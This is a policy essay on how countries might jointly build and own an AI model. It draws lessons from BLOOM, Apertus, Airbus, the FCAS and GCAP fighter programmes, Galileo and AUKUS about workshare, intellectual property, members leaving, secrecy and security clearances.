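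The simplest solution is to apply the strictest member's rules to the shared base. Tokyo would then give up an advantage that Japanese law deliberately created, and a Japanese company outside the project could train on more data than the project could. Tokyo could instead use the archive only in its own version, which it would not offer in Europe. Tapestry's design suits this well, but the more good data members reserve for their own versions, the weaker the shared base becomes. The partners could also pay the newspaper. Licences for a few thousand valuable archives would cost much less than the chips and would probably be the best use of a data budget.

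### BLOOM, a model by a thousand researchers

BigScience is still one of the best precedents for international cooperation on training data. The company Hugging Face coordinated this year-long research workshop, which brought together more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries. Volunteers in many countries chose and documented the text. In July 2022 the group released the weights of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

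BLOOM was trained in one place, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. France provided computing time worth about €3 million, and the training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors. With one host and one machine, the group avoided most of the difficulties that Palanciyan and colleagues encountered.

BLOOM was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but it did not match the best commercial models of 2022. It was trained on about two tokens per parameter. DeepMind showed in spring 2022 that roughly twenty would use the compute better, but BigScience had already fixed BLOOM's design. A company could have trained a corrected version a few months later, but BigScience had a one-off grant of computing time and volunteers with other jobs, and it never built a successor that competed with the leading models.

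### Apertus and the Public AI Inference Utility

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the developers respected opt-outs and removed personal information, and the model still competes with the best open models of its size. If so, developers can follow strict data rules and still build a useful model.

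The larger Apertus model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B but only a sixteenth of California's threshold. After a year, the model had been downloaded more than four million times, though Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive. Version 1.5, from July 2026, added support for images and audio and improved reasoning. A second generation is now being trained on thousands of processors in Lugano and should appear in 2027. In Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, co-leader Imanol Schlag describes it as the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. He justifies the project by saying that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and the article gives the June suspension of Claude as the main example.

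Two universities and one supercomputing centre, all in Switzerland, could agree on a design and repeatedly use the country's own machine. But that machine also limits the size of the model.

The international part of Apertus is the service that runs it. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, sends each user's question to whichever donated cluster has room. In its first month it had more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*. That equals about 160 GPUs running continuously. The partners included public computing centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia, as well as Amazon's cloud business.

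Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan argued in the Taipei Times in October 2025 that this coalition could point the way to a jointly owned frontier laboratory. If countries shared the cost of a base model, they wrote, companies such as Mistral and Cohere could shift up to 70 percent of their pre-training budgets to specialised models and products. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* identifies Tan as the utility's product lead, which gives him an interest in the proposal.

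The utility is good evidence that institutions in several countries can share computing power quickly and without a treaty. It is weaker evidence that they could train a model together, because it handles each question as a separate job. If a cluster in Norway fails, one in Singapore can take over, and the two don't need to coordinate. The arrangement also required little of the partners, who each lent some spare capacity to run a finished model and could stop whenever they liked.

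## Airbus and the joint fighter programmes: dividing work and intellectual property

Aircraft programmes bind their partners for decades, unlike the Public AI Inference Utility, so they must agree early on who leads, who makes which part and who owns the resulting knowledge. People who call for an "Airbus for AI" have Airbus's success in mind. France and Germany tried to repeat it with a joint fighter but abandoned the project in June 2026 after almost nine years. Britain, Italy and Japan are still developing theirs. Ownership would be harder to settle for an AI model than for any of these aircraft, because a partner with a copy of the weights has the whole product.

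### How Airbus divided the work

In September 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop a large airliner, the A300, because none of their manufacturers could afford to compete alone with Boeing and the other American companies. Britain withdrew in April 1969. Its government doubted that the plane would sell, and Rolls-Royce, which was to make the engines, had become more interested in an engine for an American airliner. France and West Germany went ahead the next month and founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970.

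Britain's departure could have seriously harmed Airbus, because the British company Hawker Siddeley was designing the wings and would have been hard to replace. But Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a contractor, using its own money and financial help from West Germany. Britain came back in 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace took 20 percent of Airbus, leaving the French and German partners with 37.9 percent each and Spain's CASA with 4.2 percent. A joint AI laboratory might similarly survive a government's departure if it employed its researchers directly.

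Each partner built different parts of the aircraft. France built the cockpit and the lower centre of the fuselage, West Germany most of the rest of the fuselage, Britain the wings, the Netherlands the wings' moving surfaces and Spain the horizontal tail. Workers in Toulouse put the sections together. Officials call such a division of jobs and contracts "workshare". It suited Airbus because engineers can fix in advance where a wing joins the fuselage, so different countries can build the two. But on the later A380, German and French engineers used different versions of the same design software, and wiring from Hamburg did not fit the fuselages in Toulouse. Deliveries came about two years late, which cost Airbus billions of euros.

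Until 2001 Airbus Industrie was a loose partnership that sold the planes and coordinated the work. The partners owned the factories and kept most of the know-how for their own parts to themselves. They hid their costs from one another, and each could earn more by charging Airbus a higher price for its sections. This was inefficient, but it let rivals cooperate without giving up their best knowledge. It took them thirty years to merge their factories and engineers into a single company.

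Governments paid much of the development cost through launch loans, which Airbus repaid with a fee on each aircraft it sold. If a government lent €1 billion and charged €2 million per sale, it needed 500 sales to recover the money, before interest. If the plane sold badly, taxpayers took the loss. Airbus built 561 A300s, but this took 36 years. In the mid-1970s it went more than a year with almost no new orders. It then lent four planes to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for six months, free of charge, and Eastern bought 23. Airbus reported its first profit around 1990 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

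The United States complained about the loans for decades. A 1992 agreement limited them to a third of a plane's development cost. In 2004 the United States left that agreement and brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU brought its own case over American support for Boeing. Both sides won their cases, but by the time the WTO allowed tariffs, Airbus was far too strong for them to stop it. The WTO allowed American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods in 2020. The two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021.

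Export controls gave the United States a quicker way to apply pressure. In 1972 the Nixon administration refused to let General Electric share the core of a new jet engine with the French company Snecma. It relented in 1973, on condition that General Electric build the core in the United States. That engine later powered many of Airbus's best-selling planes, and the A300 flew with American-designed engines from the start. Airbus shows that a joint project can succeed while depending on an American component, as long as Washington keeps allowing its sale.

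### FCAS: who leads, and who gets the know-how

France and Germany started the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017 to replace France's Rafale fighter and the Eurofighter, which Germany and Spain fly. Spain joined in 2019. The plan included a stealth fighter, drones to fly alongside it, and a "combat cloud" network for sharing data between aircraft and other forces. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus on the drones and the cloud.

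*2040, l'odyssée du SCAF* (Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret, 2020), a report to the French Senate, supported this "best athlete" rule, under which the company with proven skill in an area leads the work there. But the rule conflicted with the programme's funding, because the three countries paid equal shares and expected work in return. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so Dassault received only a third of the work on the fighter it was leading, according to SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025).

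The companies also argued about sharing intellectual property. The UK Government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note* (2023) distinguishes background intellectual property, which a partner created before the project or independently of it, from foreground intellectual property, which is created in the project. In March 2021 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, offered to share the foreground but not the background, which he considered the source of his company's competitive advantage (The Restless Technophile, *Dassault CEO shoots down German-Spanish demands over FCAS*, 2021).

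German officials wanted to be able to change the aircraft later without asking Dassault. The head of the German air force, Ingo Gerhartz, insisted on "no black boxes", as SDQuébec's *Companies seek end to haggling over FCAS rights with fresh offer* (2021) reported. Both positions were reasonable. A country that can't see how the flight controls work may have trouble fitting a new missile, but by sharing those details Dassault would have been teaching Airbus, which helps build the competing Eurofighter.

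The French senators proposed a compromise in which each company would control its inventions but give the others what they needed to maintain and develop the aircraft. They suspected Germany of wanting more. The German parliament had made its approval of an early contract conditional on a list of "key national technologies" that would be fully available to Germany. According to the French Senate's *Committee Examination* (2020), Le Gleut replied that such a programme was no place for technological catch-up. That attitude would be awkward in a joint AI project, since catching up is the main reason most members would join.

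Governments and companies agreed on intellectual property on May 14, 2021, according to SLDinfo's *FCAS Next Steps* (2021), but the dispute soon resumed over flight controls. Dassault refused to let Airbus help with them, apparently to avoid sharing know-how from the Rafale, according to Aviation Week's *After Deadlock, FCAS Partners Eventually Find Agreement*. The partners settled this in late 2022 and committed €3.2 billion to three years of design work. By 2025 Dassault was demanding 51 percent of the work and more freedom as leader. Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but not as its boss, and asked for what it called "interdependency".

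### The collapse and what each side kept

Germany pulled out of the FCAS fighter on June 8, 2026. Defence minister Boris Pistorius later blamed the companies. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reported that he also admitted too much early attention had gone to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS blames the governments, which decided in 2017 to split responsibilities equally under French leadership without checking that this could work. Tran's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026) reports that Maulny thinks Dassault should have had a larger share of the work on the fighter because it knew more about fighters.

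Maulny is more convincing, since the companies were fighting over a contradiction that the governments had created. But a better contract might not have been enough. France needed a plane that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. Dassault was also selling plenty of Rafales, so it could wait for better terms. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI had already told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that France would probably end up alone (*The Global Combat Air Programme*, 2024).

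France now plans a national fighter that will fly conventional missions in 2040, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). The air force chief, Jérôme Bellanger, wants to reuse FCAS research on stealth and other technologies, and to keep working with Germany on the combat cloud. Defence minister Catherine Vautrin said that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would help France continue (Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*). The partner that led the design could reuse most of it, and a company that led the training of a joint model would have the same advantage if the project broke up.

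France may find it harder to raise the money. Trappier has put the cost of a new fighter at well below €50 billion. He told senators in July, however, that Dassault has the skills to build one but not the money, according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*. Germany is considering whether to develop its own Airbus-led fighter or join the British, Italian and Japanese programme, and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

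### GCAP: one customer and one company

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and signed a treaty in Tokyo a year later. The treaty created an international organisation to act as the single customer. Trevor Taylor, also of RUSI, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the three countries wanted to avoid the Eurofighter process, in which a question from one company went to all the other companies, then to the management agency, then to every government, and back again.

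The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives each country the same number of representatives on the steering committee and assigns the agency's senior posts to people from different countries. The organisation has its headquarters in Britain, and its first chief executive is Japanese.

The single supplier is Edgewing, a joint company that started in June 2025. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese industry company each own 33.3 percent of it, according to Leonardo's *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) marks major milestone* (2025). Edgewing designs the aircraft and subcontracts the manufacturing to its owners and their suppliers. It will remain responsible for the design throughout the plane's service life, which the partners expect to last beyond 2070. FCAS never had such a company. Maulny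 thought one might have helped, but that Dassault would have rejected it.

Exports are contentious because Germany delayed a sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. Under the GCAP treaty, each country must support its partners' exports "to the maximum extent possible", subject to its own laws and national security. If a country objects to a sale, the three countries begin high-level consultations. The treaty does not specify what happens if the consultations fail, so a country that makes an essential part could probably still block a sale by refusing an export licence.

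The partners also want "freedom of modification", meaning each could change its own aircraft without the others' permission. Tony Osborne of Aviation Week told the International Relations and Defence Committee that it would help to separate the software that keeps the plane in the air from the software that runs its weapons and sensors. A country could then add a missile without recertifying the whole aircraft. The treaty has no clause on modification or on who owns the designs. Those terms are probably in contracts or in the programme's classified memorandum.

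| | Airbus before 2001 | FCAS fighter | GCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | a partnership that coordinated its members | Dassault, which Airbus wanted as an equal | Edgewing, with three equal owners |
| Background | each partner kept its own | Dassault refused to share it | terms not public |
| Foreground | mostly stayed with the maker of each part | partners agreed terms in 2021, then argued over flight controls | members must help it move between them; ownership terms not public |
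| Later changes | partners developed new types together | Germany wanted to make its own | each country is supposed to be free to make its own |

GCAP is in better shape than FCAS was, though it is still early. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*, reports that the three countries gave Edgewing an 18-month, £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026. The first aircraft should enter service in 2035. Britain looks like the financially weakest partner. Its defence minister, John Healey, resigned in June because the Treasury would not provide the money he thought the country needed, although the government has since budgeted £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, has confirmed that all three countries remain committed, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation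 in new fighter programme*.

Germany would need the existing members' unanimous consent to join, and Airbus's chief executive has called joining "possible" (Antena 3's *După eșecul proiectului franco-german, Airbus ar putea intra în consorțiul Marii Britanii*). When Saudi Arabia wanted to join in 2024, Bronk warned that adding another large member would force the partners to undo their workshare agreements and miss their 2035 target, and that Japan would then leave. The same objection applies to Germany. A successful joint AI laboratory could also become hard to join, even for a country that could contribute money and chips.

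### Background and foreground in a model

Suppose Mistral brings its training code to a joint project and a group of Canadian hospitals brings medical records. Both are background. The finished weights, the new training methods and the records of every experiment the project runs are foreground.

In an aircraft, engineers can often keep one company's background in a sealed unit that the others plug in but can't open. Nobody can seal off part of a model's weights this way, because training mixes the influence of the hospital records with that of everything else. Members would therefore have to accept before training that anyone who receives the weights also benefits from everybody's data and methods. Mistral could still keep its code private, because the weights run without the code that trained them. But then its partners could not train the next model without Mistral and would have the black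 box that Gerhartz complained about.

The project also needs a rule for later versions of the model. If a Japanese company paid to train the shared model further on robot data, its European partners might want the result. The project could let the company own its changes but require it to license them to the other members after, say, six months. According to the UK guidance, the right to use something often matters more than owning it. A German factory could use the robot model under such a licence while the Japanese company kept ownership.

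### Why secrecy matters more than patents

A patent gives an inventor up to 20 years of exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. Patents are poorly suited to most training methods because they can take years to obtain, by which time the method may be out of date, and because a competitor could use the published method unnoticed inside a data centre. European law also excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such from patents, although inventors can patent some technical uses of them.

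AI companies therefore rely heavily on trade secrets. Trade secret law protects valuable information without registration, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently, and it is of little use once the secret is public. Model weights also depend on secrecy, because copyright protects human creative choices and it is unclear whether it covers billions of numbers set by an automatic process.

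If six governments and several companies share the project's secrets, carelessness by any one of them could expose those secrets. Researchers who change jobs also take methods with them. The partners could limit the damage by giving few people access to the full training recipe, but they would then have to explain to the other members why those members are paying for knowledge they aren't allowed to see.

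### When a member leaves

A country that leaves a fighter programme may keep copies of the drawings, but it still needs factories, suppliers and years of test flights before it has a plane. But the weights of even a trillion-parameter AI model fit on a portable disk and run on rented chips. A departing member can promise to delete its copy, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Its former partners might recognise the model from its answers if the country sold it publicly, but they would probably never learn that a ministry was using it internally.

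Governments are also hard to sue. The GCAP treaty requires members to settle disputes about the treaty by consultation and does not provide for a court. Under a similar treaty for a joint model, if a former member kept using the weights, the others could do little more than complain.

Suppose three countries spend €4 billion on a model, one of them pays 20 percent (€800 million), and each receives a copy of the weights. If the country that paid 20 percent leaves a month later, it keeps a complete model for a fifth of the cost. A partner with a 20 percent share of Airbus made the wings, so it could not have left with a complete aircraft.

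C's legal options depend on who owns the model. The table applies if the law recognises some ownership right in the weights and the members have not agreed on anything more specific.

| | Joint ownership | A common company owns it and grants licences | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A, B and C, though some laws require the others' consent | A and B; C only if its licence continues after it leaves | anyone |
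| Modify | the same | A and B, within their licences; C only if its licence continues | anyone |
| Sell | usually requires some agreement among all three | the company, and any member whose licence allows it | anyone, unless the licence forbids commercial use |
| Publish the weights | requires all three to agree, if they are a shared secret | the company decides | already public |

**Joint ownership** would complicate C's departure. The default rules differ by country and by type of right. For example, a co-owner of a patent can license it without the other owners' consent in the United States, but not in Britain. Unless a contract provided otherwise, years after C had stopped paying, it might be able to block a licence that A and B wanted to sell. The UK guidance advises officials to avoid joint ownership in general because it adds complexity and risk without much benefit.

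**A common company** would make C's exit simpler, since C's licence can end on the day it leaves. The company could not stop C from secretly running its copy, but could make it risky for C's firms to sell the model to banks and hospitals abroad. If voting shares follow payments, however, A has 50 percent and B and C together have 50 percent, so the company can deadlock. If A and B then buy C's shares in proportion to their own, A has 62.5 percent and can outvote B on everything. B would be wise to demand a veto over major decisions before joining. Edgewing avoids these problems by giving each of its three owners an equal share, which is easier to defend when no country is paying half the cost.

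**Open release** removes the dispute over copies, because everyone has one. It also removes a reason to pay, since C could have had the same model for free. Governments might still contribute to influence the languages and data in the model or to attract jobs. EUROPA's members have already accepted open release. But if an open model turned out to be dangerously good at hacking, no member could withdraw it.

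The best protection for A and B is that C's copy will soon be out of date and C has given up its right to the successor. If the successor also costs €4 billion, A and B will pay €2.5 billion and €1.5 billion, each a quarter more than before. If A had left instead, B and C would each pay twice as much, and the project would probably end. The members could reduce this risk by committing to several models in advance and charging a fee for leaving. GCAP requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and meet its commitments until it leaves. According to Taylor, Britain had to pay tens of millions to leave Boxer, a joint armoured vehicle project.

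The members could also keep the weights at one site and use the model over a network, so that nobody could leave with a copy. They could then cut C off within minutes, but the host country could do the same to B.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Pre-training can't be divided the way an aircraft can, with one country building the wings. Even with distributed training, every site works on the same weights, and one team has to decide on the design and the data mix. Members can divide the supporting work, such as licensing archives, writing practice tasks, testing security and adapting the model to their own languages. Osborne's separation between flight software and mission software is a reasonable analogy for a shared base model with national versions. But the most prestigious work would go to one team, as it did on the FCAS fighter, and governments that paid for a third of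 the project would want a matching share in return.

A joint laboratory would have less to divide than an aircraft programme, so it might spend less time negotiating. Governments could put the data centre in one country and the headquarters in another, and rotate the director's job. They would have to accept that some partners' researchers, like Dassault's designers, are better at some things than others'. If Mistral led the training, a German or Canadian partner should get good access to the results but not necessarily an equal number of engineers on the core team.

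Fighter and AI development differ even more in speed. FCAS began in July 2017, a month after researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When the fighter project collapsed nine years later, its demonstrator had not flown, while OpenAI had gone from its first GPT model to GPT-5.5. GCAP took more than three years to get from its launch to Edgewing's first contract, which is quick for a fighter. A joint AI laboratory that took as long would start training with a plan several generations old.

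One advantage of short cycles is that the partners in a joint model would not have to agree on arrangements that last beyond 2070. They could commit to two or three models, see who did good work, and renegotiate. Their costs would be harder to recover, though. Airbus lost money for about twenty years, but it could sell the same type of aircraft for decades and repay its launch loans from the sales. A model might have a year to earn back its cost before customers moved on to a better one, and by then the governments would already be paying for the next.

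## Galileo and AUKUS: sharing secrets among allies

A joint project that can't patent its methods, and can't sue a government that keeps a copy of the weights, depends heavily on secrecy. Allies already share secrets, but under rules that exclude some allies. Britain helped to build Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and lost its place in the encrypted part when it left the EU. In AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, American arms-export rules slowed joint work on new technology for years, even though the three countries share more intelligence with one another than almost any other countries do.

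### Britain's exclusion from Galileo's encrypted service

Galileo's ordinary signal is free, and most modern phones use it. The system also broadcasts the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted government signal that is harder to jam or imitate. Armed forces, police and emergency services can use it with their government's approval.

The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives every member state unlimited access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service. A non-member needs two agreements with the EU. The first commits it to protect classified information as well as a member state would. The second sets the terms on which it may use the service, and can allow its companies to make receivers but not the security modules that handle the receivers' encryption.

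Britain was still a member when the EU adopted this rule. It later put about £1 billion into Galileo, according to Protothema's *UK won’t be involved in Europe’s Galileo satellite navigation program*, and a British company, Surrey Satellite Technology, supplied the navigation payloads for most of the satellites. In January 2018 the European Commission reportedly told the British government that a departing member should not have access to sensitive information about the PRS. Contracts worth up to €400 million were at stake for British companies, according to Verdict. In June the other member states voted to start the next round of contracts without British bidders.

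Both sides had a case. A country that helps design an encryption system learns its weaknesses and still knows them after it leaves. But Britain had offered unconditional cooperation on security after Brexit, and it did not want its armed forces to rely on a signal whose protection British engineers could not inspect. The German air force made the same complaint about black boxes in the FCAS fighter, but Britain had already helped to build the system it would be unable to inspect.

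The rule allowed Britain to become a user of the PRS, but not to keep a member's role in developing it. Theresa May's government judged this inadequate in late 2018 and began planning a British system, at a cost of up to £5 billion according to SatNews' *UK to Launch £5Billion Galileo Replacement as MoD Identifies EU ‘Security Flaw’* (2020). That was about five times what Britain had paid into Galileo. The government cancelled the plan in September 2020. According to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*, British users kept the free signal, but the government lost the PRS and British firms lost future contracts. The EU also moved Galileo's back-up security centre, with up to 30 jobs, from Britain to Madrid, The Independent reported. Britain's forces still have the encrypted signal of the American GPS, so the dispute left them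 more dependent on the United States.

In December 2020 Britain and the EU signed an agreement on classified information, the first of the two agreements that the PRS requires. They never signed the second, and in 2022 Britain repealed its own regulations on the PRS.

### Canada's terms

At their October summit in Montreal, Canada and the EU opened negotiations on Canadian access to Galileo's navigation services and exploratory talks on IRIS², the EU's planned network of secure communications satellites (Boucher, 2026, *Canada-EU summit opens talks on Galileo and IRIS² access*). They have yet to agree terms.

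Canada has had an agreement on classified information with the EU since 2017, so for the PRS it would need only the second agreement. Under the 2011 rule, Canadian companies could then make receivers but not the security modules. Ordinary Galileo work is easier to open to non-members. Switzerland, which is also outside the EU, will contribute to Galileo and get access to procurement under a new treaty, according to EUSPA, the EU's space agency.

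Canada had to negotiate separately with the European Space Agency (ESA), which develops Galileo satellites for the EU but is not an EU body. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada and European Space Agency sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026) says that the lack of a secrecy agreement had limited Canadian companies' access to valuable ESA programmes. Canada had cooperated with ESA since 1979 but did not sign the agreement until April 2026. Partners who get on well can therefore take decades to agree on how to handle secrets if nobody treats it as urgent.

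If a joint AI laboratory worked under the EU's own security rules, Britain, Canada and Japan would probably be in the position that Britain rejected in 2018. They could use the model and perhaps build products on it, but they could not do the most sensitive work, however much they paid. A new treaty could give all the founders equal access, as the GCAP treaty tries to do for its fighter jet. The new treaty would also need a rule for what a departing member's engineers may keep working on.

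### How American rules slowed AUKUS

AUKUS began in September 2021 with two pillars. Pillar One is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar Two covers joint work on other military technology, including AI, undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and quantum technology.

Pillar Two soon ran into the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US State Department's rules on arms exports. These are separate from the Commerce Department rules that stopped access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. ITAR covers weapons and military equipment, technical data about them, and advice from American experts. An American company generally needs a licence to share any of these with a foreigner, who then needs American consent to pass them on. Tom Corben, a researcher in Sydney, said part of the problem was whether "an Australian technician is even allowed to look at that technology"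 (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says*, 2025).

Congress ordered an exemption in December 2023, on condition that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to American ones. Australia passed a law in 2024 that created criminal offences for unlicensed transfers. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), and the exemption took effect on September 1, almost three years after AUKUS began.

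Approved companies and agencies can now exchange most military technology within the three countries without a licence. More than 700 organisations in Australia and Britain had registered by the time the U.S. Department of State issued its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). But each country keeps a list of excluded technologies. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that about 18 percent involved something on the American list. Deciding them took 16.6 days on average.

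Those figures are good for ordinary trade but less reassuring for a large project, which needs many transfers. If each transfer had an independent 18 percent chance of needing a licence, a project with ten transfers would have an 86 percent chance of needing at least one licence (1 − 0.82¹⁰). In practice, the excluded items are concentrated in the most sensitive fields, such as missiles, counter-space weapons, submarine technology and protections against tampering, so some projects rarely need a licence while others need them constantly.

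The exemption also does not extend beyond the three countries. A British company that wants to send an American component to Japan or Germany still needs permission from Washington. The State Department declined one company's proposal for a general licence covering NATO and Five Eyes countries for AUKUS work. It also refused to add Canada to the exemption, because Congress had not included Canada. Canada has an older exemption, which Washington narrowed in April 1999 after unauthorised re-exports of American equipment. The United States widened it again in 2001, after Canada tightened its controls.

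ITAR can apply even when no American technology changes hands. One company asked whether the exemption would cover an American firm advising an Australian ministry on classified intelligence equipment, using only Australian information. The State Department answered that it would not if the advice itself counted as classified, because the United States also wants to control how American expertise is used. An American researcher in a joint AI laboratory could face a similar problem if the laboratory adapted its model for weapons. Work on a general-purpose model would normally be outside ITAR.

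### What Pillar Two had delivered by 2026

British MPs were unimpressed with the exemption's first year. Fred Thomas, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, relayed an industry complaint that "there may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025)). In April 2026 the Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress on Pillar Two "inadequate" and recommended pausing plans to admit more countries until the first three had produced results.

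The partners announced their first major Pillar Two project a month later, on May 30. They plan to develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for undersea drones and to have the first in service from 2027, with £150 million from Britain. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitted that up to that point "we talked too much and delivered too little". Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) notes that classified payloads for undersea drones were still on the excluded list, so the project's most sensitive parts might need licences. At the meeting where they announced the project, the partners also promised to shorten the list.

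Washington has since relaxed other rules. In September it removed some simpler undersea drones of up to 8,000 pounds from the list of controlled weapons, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). It is also preparing a general licence for certain shipments to a small group of trusted governments, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

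ITAR is probably no longer the main reason for the slow start. The Defence Committee wanted more British companies, especially small ones, to use the reforms that already existed. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), Australia and the United States similarly urge companies to use exemptions instead of applying for licences by default. Companies are understandably cautious, because wrongly relying on an exemption risks prosecution, while applying for an unnecessary licence only loses time. Pillar Two also had no major funded project for more than four years, a problem that even a perfect exemption would not have solved.

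### Three systems of secrecy

Security clearances, which governments grant to let people see secrets up to a certain level, caused further trouble. The engineering company Mott MacDonald told the Defence Committee that British specialists can lose their clearances while working for an AUKUS partner and have to reapply when they return. Sophia Gaston of King's College London told a House of Lords inquiry that recognising each other's clearances was difficult even under the Biden administration, and that the decisions ultimately rest with Washington (International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK’s future relationship with the US* (2025)).

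A wider coalition would have to combine three systems.

| | Five Eyes | NATO | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | agreements among intelligence agencies, beginning with a British–American one in 1946 | a common security policy for all members | EU law, binding on institutions and member states |
| Who clears people | each country, by its own standards | each country, to NATO's minimum standards | each country, to the EU's minimum standards |
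| How outsiders see secrets | the country that produced them agrees | a security agreement with NATO, and the producer's consent | a security agreement with the EU, and the producer's consent |
| Useful partners outside | Japan, South Korea, most of Europe | Australia, Japan, South Korea | Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea |

Someone with a clearance also needs a reason to see a particular document and permission from whoever produced it. A Polish engineer may hold both NATO and EU clearances because Poland checked her background to both standards, but they give her no right to see a British intelligence report, which Britain may never have agreed to share with Poland. An Australian with the highest national clearance has no automatic right to see an EU document either.

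Japan has less experience with clearances for private companies. Its 2013 secrets law covered defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism, and Japan did not start a clearance system for sensitive economic information until May 2025. A Japanese AI engineer is therefore less likely to hold a clearance than a British engineer at a defence contractor.

### The intelligence that Britain, Canada and Australia could lose

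The United States provides much of the intelligence shared among the Five Eyes. Britain also relies on American-made missiles for its nuclear deterrent, Canada shares its air defence with the United States, and Australia is waiting to buy three American submarines under AUKUS. France would have much less to lose than Britain, Canada or Australia if Washington objected to a joint model.

The United States has restricted intelligence sharing to put pressure on friendly countries before. After New Zealand turned away a US warship in 1985 because it might carry nuclear weapons, the United States cut back the intelligence it shared, though New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during an argument over peace talks. American officials also warned Britain that they might share less if it let the Chinese company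 Huawei supply its 5G phone networks. Britain gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020 and banned it that July, though the official reason was that new American export controls had made Huawei's equipment less reliable.

No public evidence shows Washington threatening to limit intelligence sharing over a joint AI model. But Patrick Leblond of the University of Ottawa expects the current US government, and perhaps later ones, to try to stop allies from banding together to reduce their dependence on the US. "Divide and conquer, that's the power approach," he said in CityNews' *AI, resources and water bombers* (2026).

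The United States is unlikely to cut off intelligence sharing entirely, because it also benefits. Britain's signals agency covers places that American agencies cover less well, and the Pine Gap base in central Australia supports American satellites. A partial restriction is more plausible. If Washington stopped sharing reports on cyberattacks, British ministers would have to weigh immediate danger to hospitals and power companies against a model that might be useful in three years. That possibility alone could make British, Canadian and Australian officials reluctant to join.

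They could lower the risk by telling Washington about the project early and inviting American agencies to test the model for dangerous abilities. But the project could not give those agencies a veto over releases without losing much of the independence it was meant to provide.

### Who may see the weights

Few people in a joint laboratory would need a copy of the weights. Most users could send questions over a network, and engineers could run experiments on locked machines that let out results but not the model. A small group would need direct access, and a smaller one would know the complete training recipe. Each government will want its own people in those groups, partly for fairness and partly to be sure that nobody is hiding anything, which would make the groups larger than is best for security.

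Classified training data would make this much harder. Suppose Britain contributed intelligence on foreign hackers and the EU contributed classified reports on attacks against power grids. Because a model's weights can reveal its training data, both would want to approve anyone who handled the weights. Some of the British material would probably have come from American agencies, and Britain would need their permission to use it. The United States would then have a say over a model it had not helped build. The laboratory should therefore keep classified data out of the shared model and let each country add its secrets to its own copy, on its own computers.

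Background checks would also shrink the pool of researchers. Britain normally expects five years' residence for its standard clearance for secret material and ten for its highest clearance. Researchers recruited back from California might not qualify because they have been living abroad. Many others come from countries that security agencies worry about. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than from the United States. If American companies become more nervous about foreign staff, willingness to hire them could be one of the few advantages a joint laboratory has over those companies, and excluding all Chinese researchers would give up that advantage.

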